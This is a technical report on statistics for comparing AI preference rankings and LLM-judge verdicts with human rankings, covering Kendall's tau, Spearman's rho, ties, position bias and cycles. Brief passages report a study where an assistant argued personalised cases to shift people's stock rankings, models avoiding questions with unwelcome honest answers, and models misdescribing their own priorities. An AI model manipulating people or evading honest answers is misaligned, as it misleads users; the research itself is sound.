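# Measuring how far an AI system's preference rankings agree with human ones

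## Basic terms for comparing two rankings

Rank agreement is the degree to which two orderings of the same items match. The psychologist Charles Spearman and the statistician Maurice Kendall published the standard measures of it between 1904 and 1938. People who build and test AI systems now use these measures to report how closely an AI system's preference ranking of several texts matches a person's. The texts may be chatbot answers, translations or drafts of a letter. The AI system may be the model that wrote them or a "judge", a language model that grades texts in place of human raters.

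Comparing two models, following one model through training, or deciding whether a judge can stand in for paid raters requires a numerical measure of agreement. For a single pair of rankings, it may be enough to say that the person and the model mostly agree. Several measures are available. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a paper on training language models from ranked preferences, scores a model's ordering of five responses with two correlation coefficients and an exact match, which equals one if the whole ranking is right and zero otherwise. Exact match is easy to explain but coarse, because a model that swaps the last two responses gets the same zero as a model that reverses the entire list. For this reason, most of the measures in use vary with the degree of agreement.

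In this report, an "agreement measure" is any number that describes how closely two rankings agree. In mathematics, a "metric" is more narrowly a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one ranking to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

### Preference, ties, gaps and noise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. Because the evaluation is subjective, a human ranking records what one person favours, which may not be what is better in an impersonal sense. A model can therefore match the ranking without having found the best draft.

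The two basic relations are strict preference, in which a person holds one item to be better than another, and indifference, in which the person holds them to be equal in value. Logicians usually define both using weak preference, which means "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if they hold A to be at least as good as B but do not hold B to be at least as good as A, and is indifferent if they hold each to be at least as good as the other.

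A weak order is a ranking of all the items in which some may be tied. It must be complete, meaning that every pair is either ranked or tied, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The items therefore form an ordered list of groups, with ties inside each group and strict preferences between groups. *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) calls this structure a "bucket order" and separates the groups with bars, so 1, 3 | 2, 4 means that items 1 and 3 are tied and rank ahead of items 2 and 4, which are also tied. Four items have 24 possible orders without ties and 75 when ties are allowed.

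A person may mark two items as tied on a rating form because they are indifferent or because they cannot tell the items apart, and the form usually records both the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker would call each neighbouring pair equal, yet the same drinker may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Such ties do not carry over from pair to pair, as they must in a weak order, so a weak order slightly simplifies what the person could tell apart.

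An unranked item is one on which the person gave no judgment, which is different from a tie. For example, someone who must pick one of five items and knows her favorite doesn't need to rank the other four. Recording her unranked items as tied with each other, or as joint last, adds a judgment she didn't make. Scoring unranked items is a separate problem from scoring ties.

Noise is variation in a ranking that does not come from any change in the items or in what the ranker values. People produce it when they are tired or choosing between near-equals, and models produce it too. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the language model DeepSeek ranked 96 sets of four responses twice each, with identical wording but the display order reversed the second time. Its complete ranking changed for 70 of the 96 sets, and its top choice changed for 42.

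### Counting pairs

For example, a human and a model each rank drafts from a set of five, A to E. The human has not read E, and ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. In the bar notation, this is A | B, C | D, with E missing. The model's order is B, A, C, E, D.

The two orders differ but are plainly related, and the usual way to describe the relation is to break both into pairs. Five drafts make ten pairs. Four of these include draft E, which has no human judgment, so six remain. For each of the six, the human has either a strict preference or a tie, and so does the model.

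Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, sort such pairs into five counts. Their own subject is machine translation, where researchers check automatic quality scores against human ones, but the bookkeeping works for any two rankings of the same items:

- C, the concordant pairs, which human and model order the same way;
- D, the discordant pairs, which they order in opposite ways;
- Th, the pairs that only the human ties;
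- Tm, the pairs that only the model ties;
- Thm, the pairs that both tie.

A pair with a tie on either side is neither concordant nor discordant. Every pair falls under exactly one heading, so the five counts add up to N, the number of pairs compared. (The counts C and D have nothing to do with drafts C and D; the clash of letters is an accident of convention.)

| Pair of drafts | Human | Model | Falls under |
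|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead | B ahead | D |
| A and C | A ahead | A ahead | C |
| A and D | A ahead | A ahead | C |
| B and C | level | B ahead | Th |
| B and D | B ahead | B ahead | C |
| C and D | C ahead | C ahead | C |

The result is C = 4, D = 1, Th = 1, Tm = 0, Thm = 0 and N = 6. The model's order matches four of the human's five strict preferences and reverses the one at the top of the list. The human saw no difference between the two items in the remaining pair, and the model ranks B ahead.

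A model that outputs a plain list cannot tie two drafts, so Tm and Thm are zero for every such model, good or bad. A model that scores each draft out of five would often produce ties, and both counts would be above zero.

### Four measures for complete rankings without ties

The classical measures start from the simpler case where both sides rank every item without ties. The example fits this case if we drop draft E and suppose that the human, when forced to choose, ranks B above C. The human order is then ABCD and the model order is BACD, so they differ only by a swap of A and B.

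**Kendall distance** is the number of pairs that the two rankings order oppositely. Here, only A and B are ordered oppositely, so the distance is 1. Kendall distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other.

**Kendall's tau** puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

τ = (C − D) / N = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal, and it averages 0 for unrelated rankings. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.67 means that about five in six pairs match, or 83%. Readers who take it to mean that two thirds match will underestimate the model's agreement with people.

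**Spearman's footrule** uses positions instead of pairs. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each draft's position in the human list and its position in the model list. Drafts A and B each differ by one place, and drafts C and D have the same position in both lists, so the footrule is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.

**Spearman's rho** is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of positions. For n items without ties it reduces to

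ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared position differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.80

Unlike the footrule, rho squares each difference in rank. A draft that the AI ranks three places from where the human put it adds 9 to the sum, while three drafts that are each one place off add only 3 in total.

A single swap between neighbours therefore gives a tau of 0.67 but a rho of 0.80. The two coefficients also differ on real data. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a language-model judge's scores with the mean scores of 16 human experts and obtained a rho of 0.715 and a tau of 0.606. Both are correct, but a rho from one paper cannot be compared directly with a tau from another. Verbal labels add to the confusion. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), which had people and language models rank the same outputs in a mental-health counselling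 setting, classes a tau from 0.60 to just below 0.80 as "good" agreement and anything from 0.80 as "very high". The swap in the example is good agreement by those bands, but a reader who applied them to rho would call it very high.

Other arrangements of the four drafts show where the measures part company. The human order is ABCD throughout.

| Model's order | Kendall distance | Footrule | Tau | Rho |
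|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BACD | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CBAD | 3 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| BCDA | 3 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| DBCA | 5 | 6 | −0.67 | −0.80 |
| DCBA | 6 | 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

CBAD and BCDA each reverse three pairs, so they have the same Kendall distance and the same tau. BCDA scores worse on both the footrule and rho, because the human's favourite has dropped from first place to last and the other three drafts have each moved up one place. The footrule can also give different rankings the same score. BCDA and DBCA, in the next row, both score 6, though DBCA reverses five of the six pairs and BCDA only three.

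Another limitation is that all four measures give the same score to ABDC, which swaps the bottom two drafts, and BACD, which swaps the top two. The difference matters to someone who will read only the top draft, because the two orders put different drafts first. Measures that give more weight to the top places account for this.

Each of these measures should also be reported with its chance level. Two unrelated rankings of four items agree on half the pairs on average, have the same top item a quarter of the time, and are identical one time in 24. *Who Should We Listen to More?* reports these baselines alongside its results. Its human raters agreed with one another on 48.4% of pairs across 20 sets of responses, which is about what chance would give but could be mistaken for moderate agreement without the baseline.

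### How far Kendall distance and the footrule can differ

The table might suggest that the choice between the two distances is a serious one. For complete rankings without ties, it mostly isn't. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule always lies between one and two times the Kendall distance:

Kendall distance ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × Kendall distance

The upper bound holds because the Kendall distance is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, and each swap moves two items by one place each, adding at most 2 to the footrule. The lower bound is harder to prove. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026), which applies both distances to ballots, describes the bounds as sharp, meaning that no better constants exist. It also notes that other researchers have extended them to rankings with ties.

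*A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, by Hadjicostas and Monico, takes up a stronger form of the inequality. This form raises the lower limit on the footrule to the Kendall distance plus the smallest number of exchanges, between any two items and not only neighbours, that turn one list into the other. For BACD the lower limit is 1 + 1 = 2 and the upper limit is also 2, so the footrule must be 2. For the complete reversal DCBA the lower limit is 6 + 2 = 8, which also equals the footrule.

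A list of all 24 possible orders of four drafts shows that the footrule is exactly twice the Kendall distance when that distance is 0, 1 or 2. The ratio can differ only from a Kendall distance of 3, where tau has already fallen to zero. With four drafts, the two measures therefore agree on which of two better-than-chance models is closer to the human. With longer lists, they can disagree. Suppose the human orders six drafts ABCDEF, and two models order them CDABEF and DBCAEF. The first model is closer by Kendall distance (4 against 5), but the second is closer by footrule (6 against 8). Both models are above chance, with taus of 0.47 and 0.33, so someone choosing between them would have to decide whether reversed pairs or shifts in position matter more.

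*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) used both distances to test whether personalised advice from an AI assistant changes people's rankings more. Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with the assistant, and rank them again. The assistant argued for a ranking chosen in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. Tying its arguments to the participant's own circumstances multiplied the odds of a larger change in ranking by 2.53 measured by footrule and 2.48 measured by Kendall distance.

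Rahman and colleagues' preregistration, the analysis plan filed beforehand, specified Kendall distance. They kept it as one measure of how much a ranking changed, but switched to the footrule for how far each participant started from the assistant's ranking and how far they moved towards it, because the footrule adds up displacements directly. They then repeated the starting-distance analysis with Kendall distance. The two versions of starting distance correlated at 0.93, and every conclusion stayed the same.

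This is reassuring about the study, but we can learn very little about people from the 0.93. Three stocks can be ranked in only six orders. Measured from any one of them, the Kendall distances are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the footrules are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. If all six orders are equally common, the two lists correlate at 0.934 by arithmetic alone. Rotating the assistant's ranking made the orders close to equally common, with a mean starting footrule of 2.65 against an expected 2.67. The same calculation for four items gives 0.925. For very long random rankings, the correlation approaches 3/√10, or about 0.95, a limit that appears in Ekhad's *Explicit Expressions for Many mixed moments of the Number of Inversions*. We should expect a similar correlation in any study where people give complete rankings without ties and the starting disagreement is close to random.

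The sizes of the effects were less stable than the conclusions. Starting distance correlated with movement towards the assistant at 0.40 under the footrule and 0.31 under Kendall distance. Part of that drop probably arose because both analyses calculated movement from footrule distances. Other correlations barely changed, and a few rose slightly. Either distance can be used to check whether an effect exists, but comparing effect sizes across studies requires using the same distance in each.

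### What changes with real rankings

The stock task made every participant put three items in a full order. The human in the running example did not give a full order, so none of the four measures applies until somebody decides how to treat the tie and the unranked draft. Drafts B and C share second and third place, so they have no separate positions to subtract, and draft E has no human position. Simplifying the ranking to ABCD also affected the result. If the human, when pressed, had put C ahead of B, the Kendall distance to the same model order would have been 2 instead of 1, and tau would have been 0.33 instead of 0.67. If the human really sees no difference between B and C, the model's score is close to an accident, because the same person might break the tie the other way on another day.

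Ties are common enough in practice that how they are counted matters. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of answers and marked the two as equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, their preference agreed with a language-model judge's correctness score 41 times. Agreement is 72% if ties are excluded, as they are in the paper, and 43% if ties count as failures to agree.

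## Getting a preference ordering from people and from a model

The number of ties and gaps in a comparison depends partly on how researchers collect the two orderings. A form without an "equal" option records no ties, even from someone who sees no difference, and a plain list from a model has no ties either.

### Collecting the human ranking

In a full ranking, the person puts all the items in order. This is quick for a short list, because one ordering of five drafts gives the preferred draft in all ten pairs. But unless the form allows ties, the person in the running example must submit either ABCD or ACBD, and the data will not show that the order of B and C was arbitrary. The form also needs a way to leave out draft E, which the person has not read and could only guess where to place.

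With ratings, a person or model scores each item, and the scores determine the order. This easily produces ties, including ones the rater didn't intend. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses 200 school essays that people rated from 1 to 6 in whole numbers. With only six possible scores, at least 3,234 of the 19,900 pairs (16%) must be tied, even if the raters saw a difference between every two essays. The scores can't distinguish a real tie from a difference smaller than one step.

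In pairwise choice, a rater sees two items and picks the better one. In another dataset that Brocai and Becker use, teachers chose which of two texts students would find easier to understand. Pairwise choice can pick up finer differences than a six-point scale, but it doesn't allow ties, so an indifferent rater has to pick one anyway. Asking several people helps, because a near-even split suggests that the two items are close. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most preference datasets use one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. A "no preference" option records ties directly, but it needs a separate "cannot judge" option, or people will choose "no preference" for items they haven't read.

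Pairwise choice is also slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of AI answers. They took an average of 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers differed clearly in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. At those rates, judging all 15 pairs of six answers to one question would take between 1.8 and 2.6 hours.

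### Four ways to query a model

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three ways for a language model to judge items: one at a time (pointwise), in pairs (pairwise) or as a list (listwise). A fourth method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the items' text, rather than using its written verdicts.

| Route | What the model returns | Can it express indifference? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | A score for each item | Yes, by equal scores, though a coarse scale also creates accidental ties |
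| Listwise | One order of all the items | Only if the prompt allows shared places |
| Pairwise, in both presentation orders | Two verdicts for each pair | Yes, by a "tie" answer or a rule that treats conflicting verdicts as a tie |
| Text probabilities | A probability for each item | Hardly ever, unless the researcher sets a tolerance |

For the first three routes, researchers can ask the model which draft is better or which draft this particular person would prefer. Only the second question requires the model to predict the human ranking, so a low score on the first may reflect a difference in taste.

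**Pointwise scoring** needs one query per item and has no presentation order. Its main weakness is the coarse scale. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose the model gives draft B a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 5, and gives draft C a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* also lets the user set a tolerance and treats averages closer together than this as tied, so the number of ties depends partly on the tolerance chosen.

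**Listwise ranking** needs only one query, but the answer can depend on the wording of the task and on the display order, as it did for DeepSeek in the first section. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models to rank the four options of multiple-choice questions, once from best to worst and once from worst to best. The two lists implied the same complete order for only 28% to 45% of questions, depending on the model, and GPT-4o did best. Chance would give about 4%.

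Zhao and colleagues also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing an option not reorder the others. When they removed a random wrong option, the remaining order scored between 66 and 81 for similarity to the original, where 100 means no change. Removing the correct answer lowered the score to between 50 and 66. They give no chance level for this score, so we can tell that the orders changed but not how serious the change was. These results suggest that adding draft E may change how a model orders drafts A to D.

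*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as generally more stable and closer to human judgment than absolute scoring. The two methods often disagree. In *TrustJudge*, the five-point scores from Llama 3.1 70B conflicted with its pairwise verdicts on 23% of pairs, including pairs that one method tied and the other did not. Finer scales and averaging reduced this to 15%. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores and pairwise verdicts matched on 78% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, but on only 42% when one model wrote all the answers. No other model they tested agreed with itself more often on either set.

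Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a stricter version of this comparison on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave each model a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels, followed by one of two kinds of query. In one, the model estimated the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, it was given two priced offers and estimated how far one price would have to change to make the person indifferent. The difference between two single-item answers should match the answer for the pair, after allowing for the listed prices. With 15 calls per query, the mismatch was larger than sampling error could explain in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. But the two kinds of query clearly favoured opposite offers in only one comparison for GPT-5.5 and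 six for Claude Opus 4.8, the most of any model. The dollar amounts were much less reliable than the order, so the inconsistency matters less when only a ranking is needed.

### Verdicts that depend on presentation order

Pairwise comparison needs two queries per pair, one with each draft first, so five drafts (10 pairs) take 20 queries. If the model picks the same draft both times, we have a preference. If it picks different drafts, the cause may be randomness or a tendency to favour one position.

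*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a bound to distinguish position bias from randomness. Suppose a model ignores position and picks its favoured draft with probability p each time. Its verdicts before and after the drafts are swapped then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A model that always picks the first draft shown changes its winner every time. Across the judges in the study, 55.4% of pairs changed winner, so randomness alone cannot explain the changes. The Llama and Qwen judges fell below 50%, so they could have had either problem.

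Some recent models still have large order effects. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on news summaries and found order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of those 908 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 and the first in both orders for only one. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses containing advertising, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable leaning towards either version in both test conditions.

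Repeating a query in the same order does not reveal position bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a study of video editing, three runs of Gemini 3 Pro in the same order agreed with one another on 83% to 87% of pairs, but win rates shifted sharply when the order of the videos changed.

Order effects mostly affect close pairs, so they matter less for the final ranking than you might expect from these figures. The table gives some of Brocai and Becker's results for the texts that teachers compared. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the human ranking, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column is Spearman's rho between the model's ranking and the human one.

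| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Rho with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B picked the first text shown in nearly all of its inconsistent pairs, but its ranking was still about as close to the teachers' as GPT-5.4-nano's was. Across six judges and two datasets, agreement with the human ranking correlated strongly with consistency on far pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25). However, 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for close pairs.

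The direction of the bias can also change with the material. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts in the two orders conflicted, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the teachers' texts and 3% on the student essays. A correction estimated on one dataset may therefore increase the bias on another, so querying every pair in both orders is safer.

### Cycles and the need for a repair rule

Even with one settled verdict per pair, there may be no ranking. Suppose the model puts B ahead of A, A ahead of C, and C ahead of B, and puts D last every time. No order of the four drafts fits all six answers. Someone has to choose a repair rule, and the choice changes the pair counts against the human's A | B, C | D:

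| Rule | Resulting order | C | D | Th | Tm | Thm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard "B over A" | A, C, B, D | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discard "C over B" | B, A, C, D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discard "A over C" | C, B, A, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank by number of wins | A, B and C level, then D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No repair, count the raw answers | None | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows all remove the fewest conflicting answers possible, a standard repair that *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces through earlier work on combining preferences. These repairs are equally good, but the model's order reverses none, one or two of the human's preferences depending on the repair. Using the raw answers can avoid this problem for measures that use only pair counts, but not for measures based on positions. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document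 Reranking* (2025) lists other remedies, including combining several models' judgments and using sorting procedures. Sorting always returns a list, but it does so by skipping many comparisons, so it can miss a cycle.

Kendall and a fellow statistician, Bernard Babington Smith, devised a measure of how cyclic a set of answers is. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to language models. It counts circular triads, sets of three items like A, B and C above, and compares the count with the largest possible:

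ζ = 1 − (circular triads) / (maximum possible circular triads)

Four items can have at most two circular triads, so the example scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the answers fit a ranking perfectly. Answering by coin flip makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, which gives a score near 0 for long lists.

A model can have a high ζ and still rank the same items differently from one run to the next. If it used a new random order on each run and answered every pair accordingly, it would score 1 every time, but its rankings from different runs would be unrelated. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this in three small models that prioritised people for housing or emergency care. Llama had the highest ζ on all four datasets, but Qwen had the highest Kendall's tau between repeated runs on all four.

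Presentation order also affects transitivity scores. Zhao and colleagues reported transitivity between 89% and 97%, against 59% for random answers. But they calculated it separately for each presentation order, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100%, because its answers would reproduce the order of the list. If the order of each pair is random, the same model's answers look random and produce many cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, randomised the order and found fewer cycles in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models choosing between questions). Without the six models that had strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation of −0.43 was no longer statistically significant.

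Feng and colleagues collected 30 verdicts from each of 13 models on each set of six answers, two per pair, and found the smallest number that would have to change to give a weak order. When one model had written all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.1 changes on average and Llama 3.1 8B needed 8.9. Most of Gemini's changes came from order effects. It gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, and each conflict forces at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1.

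A common rule records a tie when a model's verdict changes with the order in which the options are presented. This is reasonable for close pairs, but it treats instability as indifference. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to pick the original from two versions of a piece of machine learning research, one with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only one presentation order, its explanation in that order correctly identified the flaw 92% of the time, and recording a tie would discard that information.

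The rule also creates its own contradictions. Brocai and Becker found no true cycles under it, but in up to 29% of triads, A tied with B and B tied with C, while A and C did not tie. This is the coffee-cup problem from the first section, and it still leaves no weak order. *TrustJudge* instead adds up the model's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the model gives A 70%, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and gives A 30%, B 50% and a tie 20% when B comes first. The two verdicts conflict, so the common rule records a tie. *TrustJudge* records a preference for A, because the totals are 100 for A, 70 for B and 30 for a tie. With Llama 3.1 70B, its methods reduced the share of response sets with a contradiction from 15% to 4%.

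### Reading the order from text probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole draft as a reply to the prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually calculate this by adding the logarithms of those probabilities, and can then rank drafts from most to least probable.

Ranking replies by total log-probability favours short ones, because every extra token lowers the total. Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens. For example, a 10-token reply averaging −1.0 per token has a total of −10, and a 30-token reply averaging −0.5 has a total of −15, so the short reply ranks first until the totals are normalised.

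In 2024, Chen and colleagues used this method to check the common assumption that preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. Most of the tuned models they tested ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one less than 60% of the time. On one dataset, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored 53% to 54% with length normalisation and 40% to 42% without. At the middle of the range of training settings they considered, perfect training would have given at least 73% with normalisation and 93% without.

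People's preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer answers get lower total probabilities, so the scores below 50% don't mean that the models favoured worse answers. Normalising for length removes this handicap, but it is unclear how to make a model generate text according to normalised probabilities, so the normalised order may not describe what the model would write. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. Ranking accuracy differs from "reward accuracy", which checks whether tuning raised the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. If tuning triples the preferred answer's probability and doubles the rejected one's, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy even if the rejected answer is still far more probable.

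The tuned models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, so its figures are out of date. More recently, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* proved that ideal training on full rankings can make a model's probabilities follow the ranking, if the training does not hold the model too close to its starting point. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, two versions of the method recovered the target order better than earlier methods for training on rankings. However, another AI model supplied the target rankings, and the researchers kept only those with clear gaps between neighbouring items. We therefore can't tell from these results how often current models' probabilities match human preferences.

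### Inferring preferences from decisions

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from what it does. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which a later section explains, with an extra term to remove the effect of position. Some questions were based on what models write when free to choose a topic, and nearly all the models preferred these to every category of real user question. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't measure how far the models' orderings agree with people's.

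Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred how four models weigh different medical errors. For each case, they asked the model for the probability of a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Together, these answers imply a set of penalties. For instance, if deferring is not an option, someone who thinks a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 20%. Yamin and colleagues found the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, then checked how often those penalties led to the model's decision.

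The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, while the costs that the models reported when asked directly matched only 24% to 58%. Part of this difference is expected, because the inferred costs were fitted to those same decisions. Still, the gap was 58 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own priorities. The inferred costs also changed when the prompt included a probability, so they describe a model under a particular prompt.

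Inferring a model's trade-offs can reveal disagreements that a correlation misses. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) turned five models' pairwise choices between blood-glucose profiles into rankings. Newer models' rankings agreed more closely with an index based on expert judgment, but small changes to the profiles showed that models sometimes weighed mildly low and mildly high glucose differently from the index.

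### What to record

Anyone reporting a model's ranking should record the exact prompt, including any scoring guide. Feng and colleagues had models write a guide once per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. The report should also give the model version, reasoning setting and temperature (which controls randomness). Wang, Lobanova and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and Pokharel and colleagues used 0.1, so we would expect the amount of variation between runs to differ for that reason alone.

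The record should give the order of the options in every query and separate repeats that keep that order from repeats that reverse it. It should also include the raw answers, the repair rule and any tolerance for ties, so that others can try a different rule.

Invalid answers need their own count, including refusals, answers that name neither draft and lists that omit an item. If a model gives no usable answer on 10 of 100 pairs and matches the human on 72 of the other 90, its agreement is 80% of the answered pairs but 72% of all pairs. Both figures are worth reporting. Recording the ten as ties would be a mistake, as it would be for items a person left unranked.

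## Scoring ties

When a person ranks two drafts as tied, a measure can count the pair as agreement, count it as disagreement, or leave it out. The right choice depends on why the person tied them and how someone will use the model's ranking.

### What a tie means

If a person is indifferent between drafts B and C, the tie is a judgment, and ranking B ahead of C is an error. If the person couldn't decide, there is no judgment to match, so the model may order the pair either way. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) quotes a passage in which Kendall drew the same distinction.

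Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, give an example of real indifference. A user who needs protection from rain wants an umbrella or a raincoat and doesn't mind which. A jacket comes next, and a laptop and keys tie for last. One assistant ties the umbrella and raincoat for first and the other three objects for last, so it can't choose between a jacket and keys, although the user easily could. Another ranks the objects in the order raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys, so it always picks the raincoat over the umbrella. That does no harm if it only has to name one object, since the user is happy with either, but it would be a nuisance if the assistant saw an umbrella in the car and sent the driver back for a raincoat.

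Statisticians have traditionally assumed that a tie hides an order the observer couldn't see. Under that assumption, Urbano and Marrero separate two settings. Tau-a is for the "accuracy" setting, where one ranking is the truth and has no ties. An observer who ties two items has failed to tell them apart, so the pair adds nothing to the score but still counts in the total. Tau-b is for the "agreement" setting, where neither ranking is the truth. A pair that either observer ties gives no evidence about whether they agree, so tau-b reduces the total to allow for it. R Documentation's *Kendall τ Rank Correlation Coefficients*, the manual page for Urbano and Marrero's software, follows this division, and its examples don't use tau-a when both rankings contain ties.

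A human preference ranking with ties doesn't quite fit either setting. It is the reference, as in the accuracy setting, but it contains ties, while the model's ranking often has none. Urbano and Marrero left the case of truly equal items to future work, but suggested that ordering an equal pair or tying an unequal one should count as a full error.

Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, apply the same distinction to rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a list. They recommend one version when a tie means equality and two others when it means uncertainty. They also warn against breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as document number, because the rule puts tied items in the same order in both lists and inflates the score. If a person and a model both rank four drafts equally and the software then sorts tied drafts alphabetically,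 Kendall's tau is 1, although neither expressed a preference. Breaking ties at random avoids the inflation but adds noise.

How ties are handled can change scores noticeably. Corsi and Urbano compared search-engine rankings that contained ties and found that handling the ties explicitly, instead of breaking them, changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons. In simulated rankings, where an average of 54% of the items were tied, the score changed by more than 0.01 in about 70% of comparisons.

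### The measures in five counts

The table expresses the main tie-handling measures in terms of the five pair counts. The last column gives their values for the running example, in which the human's ranking is A | B, C | D and the model's is BACD. The pair counts are C = 4, D = 1, Th = 1, Tm = 0 and Thm = 0, for a total of N = 6 pairs.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.60 |
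| Tau-a | (C − D) / N | 0.50 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + Th)(C + D + Tm)) | 0.55 |
| Tau-x | (C + Thm − D) / N | 0.50 |
| Tie-aware pairwise accuracy | (C + Thm) / N | 0.67 |
| Strict preference overlap | C / (C + D + Tm) | 0.80 |
| Kendall distance with penalty, K(p) | D + p(Th + Tm) | 1.5 if p = ½, 2 if p = 1 |
| Hausdorff distance | D + max(Th, Tm) | 2 |

Gamma and the three taus range from −1 to 1, accuracy and overlap range from 0 to 1, and the two distances are 0 for a perfect match. The same model output can therefore score 0.50 on one measure and 0.80 on another.

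**Gamma** drops every pair that either the person or the model ties. This is reasonable when a person couldn't decide, but it can inflate the score of a model that ties whenever it is unsure. A model that orders one pair correctly and ties all the others scores a perfect 1.

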